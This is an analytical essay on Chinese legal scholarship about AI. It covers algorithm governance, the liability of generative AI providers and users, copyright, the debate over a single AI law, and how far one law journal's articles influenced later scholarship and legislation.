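Huang also warns that heavy use of an algorithm does not prove that people trust it. *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The algorithm paradox and institutional responses"), by Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) in a Shandong University journal, supports this with a large survey of Chinese users. Respondents were very concerned about the risks of algorithms, but they weighed this concern against the convenience of recommendations and often acted against it. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua conclude that policy should move from transparency towards "algorithm literacy". Greater literacy might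 help people use their settings, but loan applicants would still be unable to see a lender's records unless the law gave them access.

### Who answers for what generative AI produces

Searches for articles on generative AI in the Journal found none, though they may have missed some. The articles discussed here all appeared elsewhere.

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a report by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes them as the country's first legislation specifically on generative AI. The measures leave providers' liability unclear, because they define a provider as someone who offers a service, including through a connection to other companies' software, but give providers the responsibility of a producer of online content. This matters because a producer is responsible for the material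 as its own, while a service that only hosts other people's posts can often avoid liability by removing unlawful material once it receives a complaint.

Suppose a wholesaler asks a chatbot about the shop owner, and it wrongly answers that the owner has defaulted on several loans. The wholesaler then stops supplying goods on credit. If the chatbot's company counts only as a service provider, it may not have to do anything until the shop owner complains, but if it counts as a content producer, it may be liable from the start.

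Yang Xianbin (2024), a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, takes a middle position in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, published in *The Jurist*. Yang treats the provider as both a producer and the manager of a platform, with a duty to check content. A provider that neglects this duty would normally bear supplementary liability, which means paying an appropriate share of what the main wrongdoer fails to pay, and could then reclaim that amount from the wrongdoer. If the provider knew or should have known of the problem, it would be jointly liable and might also owe punitive damages. Supplementary liability works when a user deliberately makes and spreads a fake picture. It is harder to apply to the wholesaler, who only asked a question, because there is no human wrongdoer whose liability the provider could supplement.

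Xu Wei (2025) would limit the damages that providers pay. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, published in *Law and Economy* (财经法学), argues that a provider is usually careless rather than malicious, and that a false answer typically reaches few people because the chatbot gives it to one user at a time. Xu Wei would normally exclude compensation for mental distress, and would not make providers pay for further losses that follow from the content. Providers could instead send a correction to the users who saw it. A prompt correction might help the shop owner more than money would. But if the wholesaler has already cancelled the orders, that further loss is the main harm, even if only one person read the answer.

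Users can also be liable. In one case, a man used AI software to turn another person's profile photograph into sexualised cartoon images, posted one in a WeChat group they both belonged to, and continued after the victim objected. The Beijing Internet Court treated the software as a tool and held that the man had damaged the victim's reputation. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong, of China University of Political Science and Law, point out that China's AI rules mainly address providers, so courts must judge users under general laws such as the Civil Code's rule on fault. They want a clearer duty of care for users, who control the prompts, the settings and how the result is used. The cartoon case suggests that the general rule is adequate for deliberate abuse. A specific duty would matter more for someone like the wholesaler, who might pass on a false answer without checking it.

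Qin Ruibiao (2024) argues in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, published in *Presentday Law Science* (时代法学), that the Interim Measures also take their main ideas, including levels of risk and platform responsibility, from an earlier kind of AI. Regulators could once judge a system's risk from its purpose. Now one large model can draft advertisements for one company and help another assess loan applications, and its developer may not know about either use. Putting every duty on a single "provider" doesn't reflect this division of work.

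Copyright disputes concern both a model's training data and its output. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with AI, and treated the user who had chosen the prompts and settings as its author. Li Mingxuan (2025) argues in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* ("On fair use of training data for large language models"), also in *The Jurist*, that developers should be able to train on public online data without permission, because the data has too many owners, and its use is too hard to trace, for developers to negotiate with everyone. Li adds that training generally doesn't harm the owners' market. The case for an exception depends heavily on this claim, which is more convincing for an old forum post than for a news site whose readers can get the same information from a chatbot.

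### Whether China needs a single AI law

A single law could settle some of these questions, for example by dividing duties among the company that builds a model, the company that offers it to the public and the person who uses it. Two groups of scholars had published drafts by 2024, when the social science journal of Beihang University printed a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). Its editors reported that most academics wanted to speed up legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules. The opening contribution proposes giving equal weight to safety and development. This principle doesn't settle the difficult choices, since a stricter duty to check a chatbot's answers would make it safer but more expensive to run.

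Zhao Jingwu, who contributed to the symposium, also published an article in the Journal that year on what kind of AI law China needs. Another symposium contributor, Han Xuzhi, came from the Journal's university.

A new law might add little for a borrower who is refused a loan, because the Personal Information Protection Law applies whether the lender uses a simple formula or a large language model. Someone who is the subject of a chatbot's false statement has more to gain, because it is still unclear whether the chatbot's provider counts as a service provider or a producer.

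Lawmakers have so far preferred smaller steps. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content, and an amendment that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. One of the scholars' drafts, the Model AI Law, has reached version 3.0 but remains a proposal.

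## The Journal's influence on Chinese legal scholarship

Later scholars cite the Journal's articles on AI and digital law, though often only in passing. There is little sign that the Journal determined which AI questions Chinese legal scholars took up, and searches found no documented link between its articles and any statute or judgment.

These kinds of influence need different evidence. A citation shows influence if the later author would have had to write something different without the earlier article, which is rarely true when the article only appears in a list of related work. Evidence that the Journal set a topic would be that authors or editors elsewhere took up a question after it appeared in the Journal and referred back to the Journal's work on it. For legislation and courts, the evidence would be a drafting document, an official explanation or a judgment that names a Journal article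 or adopts a proposal found only in that article.

### How later authors use the Journal's articles

CNKI keeps citation totals, but searches found no dated figure for Yu's 2018 article or Zhang Xin's 2019 article. A total would also include passing mentions, so the footnotes of later work are a better guide to influence.

Huang refers to Zhang Xin's article in five footnotes. One lists it with two others, from *China Legal Science* and *Oriental Law*, as representative Chinese work on the legal regulation of algorithmic trust. Two more attribute to Zhang views of trust that Huang then rejects. In the last two, Huang relies on Zhang to describe individual rights and outside accountability, two approaches that Huang's proposal combines. This is the closest Huang comes to building on Zhang's work, although Huang could have found both approaches in other authors. These two footnotes also misprint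 Zhang's title, with "algorithm responsibility" in place of "algorithm trust", so an index that matches references by title might miss them.

Song and Zhao cite neither Yu's article nor Zhang Xin's in their survey of digital law from 2018 to 2023, although both articles were published in that period. They cite a different article by Zhang Xin, published in *Modern Law Science* in 2023, when discussing the regulation of ChatGPT.

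Song and Zhao cite five other articles from the Journal. Only one has AI in its title, a 2019 article by Zhou Shangjun and Wu Qian on the possibility and limits of AI decisions in court, which brings the Journal's known AI articles for that year to at least two. Song and Zhao cite it in a footnote as an example of work on whether AI can decide cases. Gong Xianghe's 2021 article has a larger role, as one of two that represent the middle position in a dispute over whether "digital human rights" are a new generation of rights. They make most use of Hu Ming's 2023 article, which is about experimental methods in digital law research and not specifically about AI. They cite it to support their claim that digital practice in the courts is ahead of research, and they use that claim to support one of their three recommendations, that scholars should look for new problems in practice.

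In the opening paragraph, Sun cites three articles from the Journal's fourth issue of 2024 as examples of broad writing about digital law. Sun later argues at length that digital law is a real discipline, which is also the subject of Zhang Zhijian's article. In that argument, Sun answers Song Weizhi's doubts directly but does not use Zhang's answer to them.

### Who set the topics

Sun argues that law journals now steer research as well as publish it. As evidence of their combined effect, Sun counts 6,081 digital-law articles in core journals between January 2022 and early March 2025, compared with 4,564 from 2000 to 2015. But growth across all journals doesn't show whether any journal led, or which one. Sun also observes that articles have followed new technologies and government strategy almost step by step, which suggests that the topics mostly came from outside the journals.

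Research in other disciplines supports the same conclusion. *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势*, a study of AI articles in CSSCI journals from 2017 to 2023, found that output took off in 2017 and surged in 2018, mainly in philosophy, management, education and law. Wuhan University's library counted 6,188 such articles between 2017 and September 2021, and dated the rapid growth in Chinese-language research to the State Council's plan of July 2017. The Journal is unlikely to have prompted education researchers to start writing about AI.

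The footnotes in Song and Zhao's survey allow a rough comparison with two other law journals, *Oriental Law* and *Science of Law* (法律科学), the journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law.

| Journal | Articles cited | AI or algorithms in the title |
|---|---|---|
| The Journal | 5 | 1 |
| *Oriental Law* | 7 | 1 |
| *Science of Law* | 5 | 3 |

These numbers are too small to rank the journals. Song and Zhao wrote a narrative review without stating a search method or giving counts by journal, and Song wrote one of the *Science of Law* articles. Neither they nor Sun assesses the Journal itself.

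The publication dates are more informative. *Science of Law* published two of its three AI articles in 2017, before Yu's article appeared. One of the two covered civil liability for self-driving cars and robots. The third, Zhang Linghan's article on the right to an explanation of automated commercial decisions, came out in 2018, the year before Zhang Xin's article on algorithm governance.

The Journal's 2024 issue also joined discussions that were already under way. Zhang Zhijian was responding to an article in *Modern Law Science*. Zhao Jingwu asked what kind of AI law China needs, one issue after Zhang Linghan had asked almost the same question in *Science of Law*. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan wanted a law of general provisions aimed at promoting development. The two articles appeared too close together for one to have prompted the other, so both were probably responses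 to the same talk of legislation. Mei Xiaying has since continued the discussion in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025), part of a themed section in *The Jurist*, arguing that the time was not yet fully ripe for a single AI law.

*Oriental Law* commissioned articles on humanoid robots, which is the best-documented case of an editor setting a topic. No similar account exists for the Journal's 2024 issue, though its three articles on the nature of digital law look planned.

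The Journal's editor, Ma Changshan, helped to set topics, but largely by writing for other journals. Song and Zhao cite four of Ma's articles, none of them from the Journal. One, in *China Legal Science*, presented digital human rights as a fourth generation of rights, and Liu Zhiqiang disputed this in two other journals. Ma's early article on how intelligent networks would change law, *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (2018), appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Law* (法学研究). Because this work appeared elsewhere, Ma's influence can't simply be counted as part of the Journal's.

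### Liu Yanhong's charge of false problems

Liu Yanhong argued in *Oriental Law* in 2019 that AI had spread as a topic without producing much knowledge, and made three complaints.

One of Liu's criticisms was that scholars called things AI when they weren't. Liu found that some scholars discussed theft through cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Others began their arguments with a 2015 case in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant. Liu replied that the robot was ordinary automatic machinery, and that by the same reasoning a tractor that injured a farmer would raise a question of AI law.

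Liu also complained of invented problems. Liu's main example was Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. Liu regarded this as a publicity stunt from which lawyers could learn nothing about legal personality. Liu's list of imagined worries also includes the idea that algorithms will replace human law, which is Yu's thesis, though Liu doesn't name Yu.

Liu's last complaint was that scholars proposed new policies without working out how they would fit existing law. For example, if an AI system owned the copyright in a song, could it sue its developer for taking the credit? Would the developer need the system's consent to change its code? Liu thought that scholars who wanted to make AI a legal person had to answer such questions together but had not done so.

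The editors of *Political Science and Law* (政治与法律) had given Liu some reason to worry. In their introduction to three articles they had commissioned for the first issue of 2019, they mentioned concern that people might mistreat highly intelligent robots. But one of the three, Zhang Shouwen's *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* (2019), is about how to apply tax, finance, competition and consumer law to the AI industry, which governments have to settle whether or not robots can suffer.

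Liu's first complaint also depends on a very demanding definition. Liu adopts a list of five marks of intelligence, including self-awareness and creativity. Few people would have called any system in use in 2019 self-aware, so by this standard nearly every article about actual AI was mislabelled.

Sun, writing in 2026, accepts much of the criticism, agreeing that many articles follow trends and that basic principles such as freedom of contract have survived digital technology. But Sun thinks rejecting all forward-looking research would be an overreaction, because technology can change suddenly and a mistaken theory does less harm than having none. Shi Guanbin made a similar case in December 2019, without naming Liu, arguing that scholars should prepare the theory of legal personality for AI in case legislators needed it.

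Song and Zhao list "academic bubbles" first among the field's weaknesses, and agree that some authors simply transplant computing terms into law. They also complain that research lags behind practice, since companies that trade data had worked out their own rules while academics were still debating in the abstract. This complaint is compatible with Liu's, because scholars can spend too much time on conscious robots and too little on data contracts.

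Liu called copyright in AI output a false problem, but it proved to be a real one when the Beijing Internet Court had to rule on it in 2023. The court did so using existing law, as Liu had said courts could. Liu also described court AI as little more than a tool for tasks such as transcribing speech and finding past cases. AI has since become far more capable, which supports Sun's point about sudden change.

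The three complaints are not equally fair to Yu's article in the Journal. The first is partly fair. Yu's main argument is about machine learning, but the article also covers smart contracts, which are automatic in the same way as a cash machine and don't learn. Yu includes them because they might replace law, which is a different reason.

The charge of a false problem is less convincing. Yu gives no evidence that courts are losing their function, so the "death" of law is speculation. But the question behind it doesn't depend on conscious machines, since it arises even with a simple speed limiter in a car. Liu's own warning that software could bring hidden bias into judgments raises a related worry, that code may settle matters people should be able to contest.

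The complaint about policy mostly doesn't apply to Yu, who proposes few policies. Liu might still object that Yu neglects legal doctrine, the detailed interpretation of existing rules. But doctrine alone can't show what law is for or whether something else could serve the same purpose. Yu's later work on the problem in *Peking University Law Journal* is more useful to a lawyer because it addresses how legal AI should be designed. It is also a sign that the question was worth asking, though Yu deserves the credit for pursuing it there, not the Journal.

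### Legislation and the courts

Of the Journal's articles, Zhang Xin's is the most likely to have affected legislation. It discussed individual rights and outside accountability in 2019, and China adopted rules on both soon afterwards. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua report that 2021 is widely regarded as the first year of algorithm governance in China. But similar proposals had appeared elsewhere. Zhang Linghan had written about a right to an explanation in 2018, and Xu Feng's article in *Oriental Law* proposed such a right in 2019. A resemblance between the later rules and any one of these articles doesn't show which of them the drafters had read, if any.

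Many Chinese legal scholars write for officials. In *法学研究目标受众选择的大数据分析*, Zhou Xiang and Liu Dongliang used machine learning to classify about 25,000 articles, published in core law journals over nearly twenty years, by intended audience. Nearly 30% were meant to serve administrative agencies or courts, and others were meant to advise legislators or political leaders. Zhou and Liu found that the choice of audience was related to how widely an article circulated and whether its author had funding. They did not measure whether officials used the advice.

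Sun doubts that much digital-law scholarship is usable, because many proposals are too vague to carry out and scholars write mainly for other scholars, who judge the results. Courts have had little occasion to use the work on judicial AI. Zuo found that the results of AI in courts had been disappointing, so an article such as Zhou and Wu's, on the limits of AI decisions, had little practice to influence.

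Zhao Jingwu's 2024 article may have a better chance, because China has committed to drafting AI legislation. If the drafters publish an explanation of their bill, readers will be able to check whether they adopted anything that only Zhao proposed.
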